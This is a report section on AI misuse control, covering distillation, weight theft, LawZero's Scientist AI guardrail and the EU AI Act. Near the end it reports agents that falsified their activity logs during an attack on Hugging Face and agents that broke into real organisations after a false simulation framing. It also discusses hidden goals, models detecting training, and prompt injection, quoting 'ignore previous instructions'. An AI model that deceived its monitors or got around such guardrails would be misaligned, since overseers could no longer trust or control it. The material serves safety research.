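### How many months the best hosted models are ahead

How much a hosted supplier can achieve by refusing service depends on how good the freely available alternatives are. Researchers usually measure the gap in time, by checking how long ago a hosted model first performed as well as the best open-weight model.

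In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the delay had averaged four months since January, using an index that combines many tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated a delay of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In summer 2026, AISI found a delay of four to seven months for cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the latest estimate, from October, for GLM-5.3.

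| Source | Ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The choice of test explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to tests they can see.

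The delay also varies by task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking for front-end coding, which is work on the visible part of websites and apps. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the newest leading models. A downloaded model may work just as well for someone who wants an agent to build websites, but someone planning a difficult intrusion would still prefer a hosted model.

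AISI's results suggest that the bans of September 2025 kept this sort of ability out of reach for about nine months. One of its tests simulates an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two months after it discovered the campaign. Anyone could download GLM-5.2, and it was probably at least as good at such work as the model the group had lost.

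This comparison is rough. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test doesn't show how either model would do against a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so they may be somewhat closer to the hosted ones than its figures suggest. The delay between hosted and open-weight models may also change. In April 2026, two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will match them.

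### Theft of the weights

Someone can steal a model's weights even if the developer never publishes them, because the weights are files that can be copied. A model with 320 billion parameters, the size of the one BenchFlow retrained, takes up about 320 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in about 43 minutes. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

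One defence is to cap how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take 32 days, while the service could still send its customers more than a billion words of answers daily. A cap doesn't help against an employee who can carry the weights out on a drive.

There is little public evidence about how often people try this. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood listed economic theft and espionage among the ways China could acquire American AI. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions one known case, the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets. That case concerned Google's computing systems for AI, not the weights of a finished model.

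A thief would get the whole model, including whatever reward training had added, and could run it without the owner seeing the prompts. Publishing the weights gives everyone the model, but a thief has reasons to keep the copy private, so theft may give it to only one government or criminal group, unless the thief later publishes the weights.

### Distillation

The other route, distillation, requires only an account. A developer sends prompts to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the answers. The student learns by predicting text, as in the first stage of any language model's training, but the text comes from the teacher instead of from people.

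The student can therefore pick up some of the behavior that the teacher learned from rewards, without being trained on rewards itself. If rewards have taught the teacher to look up nearly every answer, a student that learns to predict the teacher's transcripts will also look up nearly every answer.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that show how developers do this. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several agents, which helped a smaller model learn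 to organise such work. A student model can thus copy planning as well as knowledge.

Distillation doesn't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the developer of the student model still needs a lot of computing power. It also doesn't necessarily copy the original model's safeguards. Just Security warns that a student model can have substantial abilities with weaker limits on their use, and that its developer may then publish the weights.

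The owner of the teacher model sees the prompts that produce the training examples, but not what the student model does afterwards. Reuters found, for example, that Chinese military researchers had used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train smaller systems for defence work. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* notes that such systems can run on local computers.

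Even the prompts can be hard to recognise as misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, no more than a busy programmer might send. The supplier can see the pattern only by connecting the accounts.

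### The accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes their claim that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies alleged that Moonshot AI had used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train its Kimi models.

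The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state's role. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this is a weaker claim than government direction. The agencies also described intermediaries that remove customers' identifying information from requests before the requests reach the supplier.

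China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day, calling them groundless in fact and law (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). It described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, accused the US of double standards because American companies distil Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. The six companies did not respond to requests for comment.

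The ministry is right that distillation is common. LawAI notes that Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to one another. Distillation is also legal in itself, but Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that the American companies considered the campaigns a breach of their terms of service because the aim was to train competing models. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* observes that the Foreign Ministry's rejection addressed none of the allegations about particular companies.

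There is good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models, since some of them describe it in published papers. It is much less certain that distillation is the core of their success. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. The release dates also limit how much distillation from any one model can explain. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot AI had at most about six weeks to learn from Fable 5.

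The agencies recommended better detection and more information sharing between companies. They also suggested that suppliers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them, which could harm innocent customers. Suppose that 24,000 of a supplier's 10 million accounts belong to distillers, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. The supplier would then give worse answers to 21,600 distillers and about 100,000 ordinary customers. Asking flagged customers to prove who they are would do less damage.

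### When the predictor is a workable point of control

A supplier can do the most about misuse that needs the best hosted model and many requests. The espionage campaign was misuse of this kind. It ran long enough to attract attention, its prompts contained evidence of what the group was doing, and in September 2025 the group would probably have had to use a weaker model to avoid hosted ones.

Controlling the predictor works less well when a single answer is enough to do harm. The supplier then has no pattern of use to detect, and a ban comes too late, so it has to recognise the request and block the answer. Control also fails when an ordinary model is good enough for the task. For example, losing access to Claude would barely affect the swindler with the downloaded model.

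For harder tasks such as breaking into networks, the supplier does have control, but only temporarily. If open-weight models keep trailing the best hosted models by about six months, a new ability will be available only through monitored accounts for about that long. AISI regards this as time for defenders with access to the best hosted models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities without the safeguards. A software company may need only a few days to fix a flaw, but an organisation with old equipment that it can't easily update may still be vulnerable after six months.

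## Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no goals

Monitoring customers can stop some people from misusing a model, but it doesn't help if the model itself has picked up bad aims in training. Bengio blames such aims on imitation and rewards, and he and his colleagues have designed a predictor, Scientist AI, that is meant to avoid both. The 2012 tool ranked plans by how well they served a user's goal, whereas Scientist AI only estimates how likely a statement is to be true. LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is trying to build it.

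Scientist AI is the best current case for working on the predictor. If it succeeds, it will greatly strengthen the restriction claim, because people will be able to ask a very capable system for advice without worrying that it chose its answers to influence them. It does much less to address the wrapping claim.

### The 2025 proposal

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues divide Scientist AI into two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one gives a new drug a 90% chance of working and the other gives it 10%. The system should answer 50%, whereas a less careful system might pick one theory and answer with too much confidence.

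Bengio and colleagues propose three uses: helping scientists, checking what AI agents are about to do, and helping researchers build more capable AI more safely. They argue that probabilities are enough to choose scientific experiments, so this doesn't require an agent. In the drug example, a trial would distinguish sharply between the two theories, but an experiment would be useless if both theories predicted the same result. A short program could rank experiments by how well they distinguish between theories. This program would be a small planner, but people could read its goal and decide whether to run each experiment.

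They also expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. The 2025 argument is mostly informal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* provided the mathematics in 2026.

### Separating "someone said X" from "X is true"

An ordinary language model learns to continue whatever text it receives, including lies, threats and sales talk. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design would have a program rewrite all the training data first, a step they call contextualisation. The program states something as a fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven result. It records nearly everything else as a communication act, with the source and date. For example, it turns a false claim on a flat-earth website into a true record by putting "The Flat Earth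 Society FAQ stated in 2025" before the claim.

The predictor still has to learn which claims are true. A second model, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might explain a record. If the record is "A said X", one of the proposed statements must be "X is true". The predictor gives each statement a probability, and training adjusts the probabilities so they fit all the evidence together.

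Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. Suppose half of such products are safe, and that companies call a product safe 95% of the time when it is and 80% of the time when it isn't. The company's statement then raises the probability of safety only from 50% to 54%. If an independent laboratory approves 90% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones, its approval raises the probability from 54% to 84%. The predictor uses the company's statement as evidence without learning to make such claims itself.

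Nobody has published a program that does this rewriting. Bengio and colleagues specify what such a program must achieve but not how it would work, and deciding what counts as a fact may be hard. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement. But this is a conclusion from many studies, not a single measurement or a proof, so a strict version of the rule would put it in the data as something scientists have said.

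### Training towards the Bayesian posterior

The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement deserves after all the evidence has been taken into account:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

$y$ is the statement in question, $x$ is the context and $D_n$ is the collection of $n$ training records. The prior $P_0$ gives the probabilities before any data is seen, and favours simpler explanations of how the world works. The training objective $J$ measures how far the predictor $Q$ is from this target, and is zero only if every answer matches the target.

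Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because it depends on the prior and the data, not on what happens after someone hears the answer. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor. No computer can calculate the posterior exactly for questions this broad, so the predictor approximates it, either directly or by averaging over several of the Explainer's proposed explanations.

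They are especially concerned about unjustified confidence. With a tolerance of 10%, the predictor fails if it gives a statement more than a 95% chance when the posterior is below 90%, or less than a 5% chance when the posterior is above 10%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training. However, the proof assumes most of what one would want to know, because it assumes that the predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people will ask.

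### No training signal from consequences

Accurate forecasts can still be manipulative. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose. Training could reward similar manipulation if it scored a model on how its published forecasts turned out.

Scientist AI's training therefore uses a fixed set of past records. Training may include questions about the future, but it compares the answers with the posterior, not with what happens after release. Developers may add later events to the data for a new training run as ordinary observations, but they must not use those events to choose between saved versions of the current predictor.

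This rule would take discipline to follow, because software companies routinely keep whichever version their customers prefer. If LawZero tested two predictors in hospitals and kept the one that got more subscription renewals, it would be selecting a predictor for the consequences of its predictions. One such choice would have little effect, but hundreds in a row would start to resemble training by reward.

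The 2026 paper also defines the property mathematically. Let $\sigma$ be a way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such swap,

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and a published forecast of "up" makes "up" more likely. A predictor could steer the number to +10 by forecasting "up" whenever the number is below 10 and "down" whenever it is above. But the example is symmetrical around zero, so a consequence-invariant predictor that gives "up" a 70% chance at −5 must give "down" a 70% chance at +5. A predictor steering to +10 would forecast "up" at both points.

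Bengio and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out steering the number to zero, because pulling it towards zero from both sides is symmetrical. They haven't worked out how many useful symmetries real situations contain. A real election or company has no obvious mirror image, so the definition may rule out less there than in the example.

### The guardrail and the safety bound

Bengio and colleagues don't intend to release the predictor's answers unchecked. A program around it first asks how likely some harmful event $H$ is if it releases the answer, and how likely $H$ is if it doesn't. It then calculates the difference in log-odds:

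$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{release}}}{1-p_{\text{release}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{withhold}}}{1-p_{\text{withhold}}}$$

If the difference reaches a chosen threshold, the program withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor assigns a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, the difference would be about 3.7, so releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. The program would output "noprediction".

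The same predictor supplies the answer and judges its danger, so a predictor that consistently understated harm could get dangerous answers past the check. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would, over the whole period of use, raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a set limit. The posterior, not the predictor, supplies the probabilities for this definition. Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces such a predictor:

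$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Accurate predictors are extremely rare among untrained networks, yet training finds them, so showing that dangerous predictors are also rare would not be enough. The theorem therefore groups networks into bands with similar values of $J$ and compares dangerous predictors with others about equally far from the posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under the random settings from which training starts. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band.

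Suppose that at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and that training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times as common. The chance of ending up with one is then at most

$$100 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

The proof is that in every band, the trained predictor's chance of being dangerous is at most one in ten million, so the average over all bands can't be higher. But if training made dangerous predictors ten million times as common, the limit would be 1%, and at a billion times the theorem would set no limit. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real network, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can calculate them directly.

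### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm would take many errors that fit together. In one of the paper's examples, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and $H$ is severe harm to 100 healthy users. Causing it might take 100 harmful replies to each user, so the predictor would have to pass 10,000 replies that it should have blocked. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be

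$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

Bengio and colleagues use this only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the assumption matters a lot, because if a single flaw, such as a tendency to underrate slow psychological harm, caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as 1%. Bengio and colleagues require training to include plenty of questions about harm, which should penalise such a flaw and move the predictor into a band further from the posterior. However, the theorem covers every band, so moving the predictor to another band would not by itself make $R_{\text{shell}}$ small.

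An appendix makes the argument more precise. For each band $B$, the chance that a trained predictor in it is dangerous is at most

$$\exp\left[K_B + K_B^{\mu} + \log N_H - d_B\Psi_B\right]$$

$N_H$ is the number of patterns of error that would produce the harm. $K_B^{\mu}$ measures how much the networks favour those patterns before training, and $K_B$ measures how much training accidentally favours them. The last term measures how rare each pattern is. It should be large because $d_B$, roughly the number of different questions the predictor can answer, is enormous.

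If the first three terms add up to 100 and the last is 120, the limit is $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion. If the last term were a quarter smaller, the limit would be $e^{10}$, which is too far above 1 to be useful. Bengio and colleagues accept that the last term could shrink drastically if the harmful errors lay in directions where many similar networks have almost the same loss.

They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because training never receives a signal that a predictor is dangerous, so it could favour dangerous ones only by accident. This is plausible, and a real advantage over training that rewards results. But such accidents may be common in neural networks, which reuse what they learn. A network that predicts swindlers well already contains much of what a deceptive network would need, so the two may differ only slightly.

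| Claim | Support in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the definitions |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$ | Proved, if $C_{\text{bad}}$ is finite |
| $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small | Argued from the number of errors that harm would take |
| $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small | Argued from the lack of any reward for consequences |
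| The predictor understands factual sentences as people intend them | Assumed, with partial support from the abilities of language models |
| The posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed; developers must check it for each use |
| Nobody has rigged the prior or the data | Required |

A weaker result doesn't require $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small. If the predictor converges to the posterior, and the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, then the system becomes safe in the limit of unlimited training. The result doesn't cover predictors with finite training, which include every predictor that can be built.

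The paper proposes testing the claim about $R_{\text{shell}}$ by training many predictors and looking for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would show that the claim is wrong, but it could still be wrong if researchers found none, because they might have missed a rare type.

### Hidden goals, self-fulfilling forecasts and unspoken knowledge

Training that rewards only accuracy might still produce a network with a goal-seeking process inside it. Such a process could answer accurately most of the time and mislead people only when it mattered. Bengio and colleagues argue that the process would have to either show up in the system's explanations or keep up a coordinated pattern of errors about harm, and that such patterns are rare. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long deception harder, although a wrapper can restore some memory by including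 earlier answers in each new question, as AutoGPT did.

A related objection is that the network may contain knowledge that its outputs don't reflect. For example, it might represent internally that a software update creates a security hole and still output that the update is safe. Researchers call the problem of extracting such knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge".

Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to write its reasoning as separate statements, and that the predictor's probabilities for those statements feed into the answer. A false rationale should therefore conflict with other things the predictor has learned, and training penalises such conflicts. They concede that knowledge the network can't put into words may stay hidden, but argue that it would be dangerous only if it led to coordinated errors. This reply and the one about hidden goals both depend on the safety bound,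 so they would fail if $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$ turned out to be large.

Forecasts can also change the events they are about. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if the published forecast is low, but a 90% chance if the forecast is high, because customers would rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 2% and 90% would both be accurate. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking what would happen in an imagined world where the AI did not exist or had no influence. The 2026 design instead looks for a forecast $q$ that remains correct after publication:

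$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \text{do}(\text{publish } q)\big)$$

The "do" marks publication as an action whose effects the predictor must take into account. If several forecasts meet the condition, the wrapper chooses between them using written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. Under that rule, it would publish the 2% forecast.

This is a good answer to the charge that the predictor would secretly pick the outcome. It also means the system as a whole isn't neutral, since the wrapper's rule determines whether the bank survives. Yudkowsky's example of the patient who despairs after a fatal forecast is similar. Training would give the predictor no reason to prefer that forecast, but the wrapper would block it only if the designers had listed the patient's death as a harm.

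### Cost and competition

Branwen's argument that agents will outcompete advice-only systems also applies to Scientist AI, and Bengio and colleagues raise much the same objection in the 2026 paper. They reply that the wrapper can search databases, run simulations and use other tools, while the predictor is still trained without rewards for results.

This would recover some of an agent's abilities, but the design still rules out the trial-and-error training on whole tasks that has made current agents more reliable. A planner could partly make up for this by searching through many possible actions, which would take a lot of computation.

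The predictor would also take a lot of compute to train and run. LawZero can't adapt an existing language model, because the full design starts from an untrained network and uses only rewritten data. Each checked answer takes at least three estimates: the answer itself, the risk of releasing it and the risk of withholding it. If each estimate averaged over 20 explanations with five statements each, one answer would take at least 300 evaluations.

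Bengio and colleagues argue that rewriting the data loses no information, so the predictor could in principle learn as much as a language model from the same data and computing power. They have not yet shown this in practice. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) makes the stronger claim that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The theory supports this claim for the predictor's answers, but customers choosing between products will also care about price, speed and whether the system can finish a job.

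### An agent built on an honest predictor

The safety bound does not cover deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The 2026 paper's abstract states that the guarantees "do not preclude" using the predictor inside an agent. The paper also leaves out hostile questions, honest mistakes caused by missing data, and situations in which several such predictors interact.

These exclusions matter because Scientist AI would be unusually useful for building an agent. Bengio and colleagues require it to learn the effects of *taking* an action, which the model trained on the expert trader got wrong. It could therefore supply $P(o \mid a)$ in the planner's rule, whatever the goal.

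The harm estimates are also easy to misuse, even if the predictor is perfectly honest, because a saboteur could search for the action with the highest estimated harm. The saboteur would first have to get around the check on answers, which anyone with a copy of the weights and the surrounding program could do by deleting a few lines of code.

Scientist AI should resist prompt injection, a common kind of attack, better than current models do. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the system records only that somebody wrote them. But an attacker could still spread a harmful request over a series of questions that each look harmless. The guardrail might detect the pattern if it had the history of earlier questions, but the design treats that history as optional.

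### The predictor as a guardrail for other agents

The proposed remedy puts all the agency in a separate wrapper and has the predictor check its actions. The wrapper holds the goal, makes the plan and proposes each step. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an important service or create a new weakness. The surrounding program compares these estimates with limits people have set. It can allow the patch, add restrictions, request a different plan or refer the decision to a person.

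Bengio and colleagues also allow for using the predictor as a guardrail on an untrusted agent that wasn't built from Scientist AI, such as a current commercial model. This makes the idea easier for companies to accept, because they could keep their best agent and add a check. An automatic check also avoids much of the delay that tempts companies to remove human approval, and it could assess plans too complicated for people to follow. But a predictor much weaker than the agent might miss dangers that the agent could foresee.

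Small risks can also add up. Suppose each of an agent's actions multiplies the odds of a disaster by 1.01, which is low enough to pass the check. If the effects combine, 1,000 such actions multiply the odds by about 21,000, raising a one-in-a-million chance to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its actions, but leave the details to future work.

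A guardrail also needs accurate information about what the agent is doing. Lu and Bengio report that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had developed ways to make their activity records show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. In separate tests, Anthropic's agents broke into three real organisations after being told they were in a simulation without internet access. An honest predictor given the same false description might have rated the attacks as harmless.

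Lu and Bengio therefore call for limits on tools and permissions, independent checks of the agent's target and surroundings, and monitoring through a one-way channel that the agent can't alter, in addition to a better predictor. In their plan, Scientist AI is one of several layers of protection, so even Bengio, its main designer, does not expect the predictor to make an agent safe by itself.

### Who would have to adopt it

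A guardrail protects people only if whoever runs the agent installs it and leaves it on. The companies behind the main hosted models could do the most, because they could check requests from all their customers. But these companies would have to give an outside system access to sensitive data and accept some delay and false alarms. If the guardrail wrongly stopped 1% of actions, a task of 500 actions would be interrupted about five times. People who run OpenClaw on their own computers would have to choose to install the guardrail, and many of them want an agent because it doesn't keep stopping.

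Businesses may have a financial reason to use it. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that major insurers have been reluctant to cover losses caused by AI, so a reliable guardrail could make agents easier to insure. That incentive applies to a bank or a hospital but not to a criminal. The group that attacked about 30 organisations with Claude would have left the guardrail out of its own wrapper, though Anthropic could have added one to its service.

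LawZero would also have to decide whether to publish its own predictor's weights. If it did, outsiders could examine the predictor much more thoroughly, but LawZero could no longer keep the check in place.

### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero began with about US$30 million from donors and later received a large grant from the Gates Foundation, according to Patriquin's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* in The Logic. In July 2026 it had roughly 40 staff and hoped to reach 100 within a year. Patriquin reports that LawZero first aims to build a guardrail that attaches to other companies' models, and that it hopes to work with firms such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. It might eventually build a completely new model that could compete with ChatGPT or Claude.

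In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to the project (LawZero, 2026). Soltys (2026) reports that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a partnership to provide computing power in Canada. This is a large sum for safety research, but in spring 2026 Anthropic brought in more revenue than that every three days.

So far, LawZero has published much more theory than evidence. Its research page lists no test of a trained Scientist AI predictor or guardrail. It does list an experiment on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy.

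One of these disturbances resembles a technique that developers use during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained and could behave differently after release. This makes the worry about hidden goals more concrete, but it doesn't show whether Scientist AI would avoid them.

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Researchers could run some useful tests before a full system exists. Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining an existing language model on rewritten data to see whether it becomes more honest and reasons better. Researchers could also ask a predictor about the same claim in different words and languages, and check whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X". If a small predictor failed these tests, researchers would have little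 reason to trust a larger one as a guardrail. LawZero is already researching agents built on the predictor, and the safety bound does not cover those agents.

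## The EU AI Act and the choice between regulating models and systems

If a law required companies to install a guardrail like LawZero's, lawmakers would have to decide whether the duty falls on the company that makes the model or the one that turns it into a product. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts duties on both. Its rules for general-purpose models already apply, but the EU has postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

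The Act has no category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system, so the rules for both can apply. Staes-Polet (2025) comes to the same conclusion in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on a report by the nonprofit The Future Society.

The Act also does not separate tools from agents. It defines an AI system as one that produces outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), how the Act applies depends on a system's purpose and risk class and on each company's role, not on whether the system has an agent's architecture.

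### Duties on the developer of a model

Under *Article 53* of the EU AI Act, any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has four main duties. It must document how it trained and tested the model, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model and its weights under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

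That label is meant for the most advanced models. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it would take $1.08 \times 10^{25}$ and be just over.

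Article 55, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, also requires developers of these models to test them, including by deliberately attacking them, and to reduce any systemic risks they find. Developers must report serious incidents and protect each model and the computers it runs on against intruders.

Regulators can apply the threshold before anyone has tested a model, but it measures only the predictor. A wrapper adds nothing to $C$, however much it adds to what the model can do. Suppose a developer trains a model with $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and a wrapper then improves its performance on some tasks as much as five times the training compute would. On those tasks, the model performs like one trained with $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, but the presumption doesn't apply.

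The European Commission can correct for this by designating a model as posing systemic risks. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that some models below the threshold may pose such risks because of their reach, scalability or scaffolding. Its guidance on agents adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. But the Commission has to notice the model first, and a wrapper may appear long after the model.

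The threshold may come to cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Act's code of practice for the most advanced models raised this concern in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and also consider measures of capability.

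The same experts wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, or about 7 to 20 officials for each of those companies. This is a practical argument for regulating models, since no government could give that much attention to thousands of small companies that write wrappers.

### What the Code of Practice assumes about wrappers

The Commission published the Code in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show that it meets its duties some other way. The safety chapter formally concerns models, not systems, but it requires developers to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software people will build around a model and the computing power it will have when in use.

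When testing a model, a developer must elicit at least as much capability from it as the relevant attackers could. The tests must also match how people are likely to use the model, with equivalent scaffolding or tools, including its use in products the developer is planning and in the kinds of products it knows people already use with similar models.

Under these rules, Anthropic could not have relied on testing Claude Opus 4.5 only in CORE-Agent, because its own Claude Code was already in wide use. A developer testing for cyberattacks should now assume that attackers have a wrapper like the one used in the 2025 espionage campaign.

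The Code lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk. Capabilities include long-range planning and the use of tools. Propensities are tendencies, such as resisting changes to a goal. Affordances include access to tools, computing power and physical systems. A developer therefore can't call a model safe just because it is released without tools.

Developers must also update their safety report when a model gets new tools or when people start using it in materially different products. A developer that wants to let its own model make bank transfers must finish the new assessment before releasing the feature. If someone else publishes a much better wrapper, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after finding out to complete the update. The Code suggests watching software repositories and public forums, where such a wrapper would probably appear.

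The Code requires a safety margin in case tests underestimated the model, including what it could do with wrappers that nobody has invented yet. This is close to the buffer that Davidson and colleagues proposed, but the Code doesn't say how large the margin must be. Developers also set their own levels of acceptable risk, so the Code's effectiveness depends a lot on how carefully the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, reviews their reasons.

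Under one exemption, a developer need not follow the Code's rules against model theft if its model is less capable than some model that anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little. Open-weight models are about half a year behind the leading hosted models, so a leading hosted model could qualify for the exemption within a year of its release.

The Code is weakest on harm that no single model causes. Gardhouse and Oueslati, in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, point out that the Code recognises risks from interactions between agents but doesn't explain what developers should do about them. For example, two shops' pricing agents might keep raising prices in response to each other. Each model's output would look reasonable, and testing either model alone would reveal no problem.

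### High-risk systems and the postponement

The Act's heaviest duties on systems depend on what a system is for. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or such a product itself. It is also generally high-risk if its intended use falls within one of eight areas, including education, employment and the administration of justice.

Under the European Commission's *Employment* guidance, whether a system is high-risk has little to do with its autonomy. A program that only ranks job applicants is high-risk, even if a recruiter can review and override every ranking. A program that arranges interviews, contacts candidates and sends reminders is exempt, because it has no influence on who gets the job. The stricter rules therefore apply to the ranking program, which is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and not to the scheduling program, which is closer to an agent.

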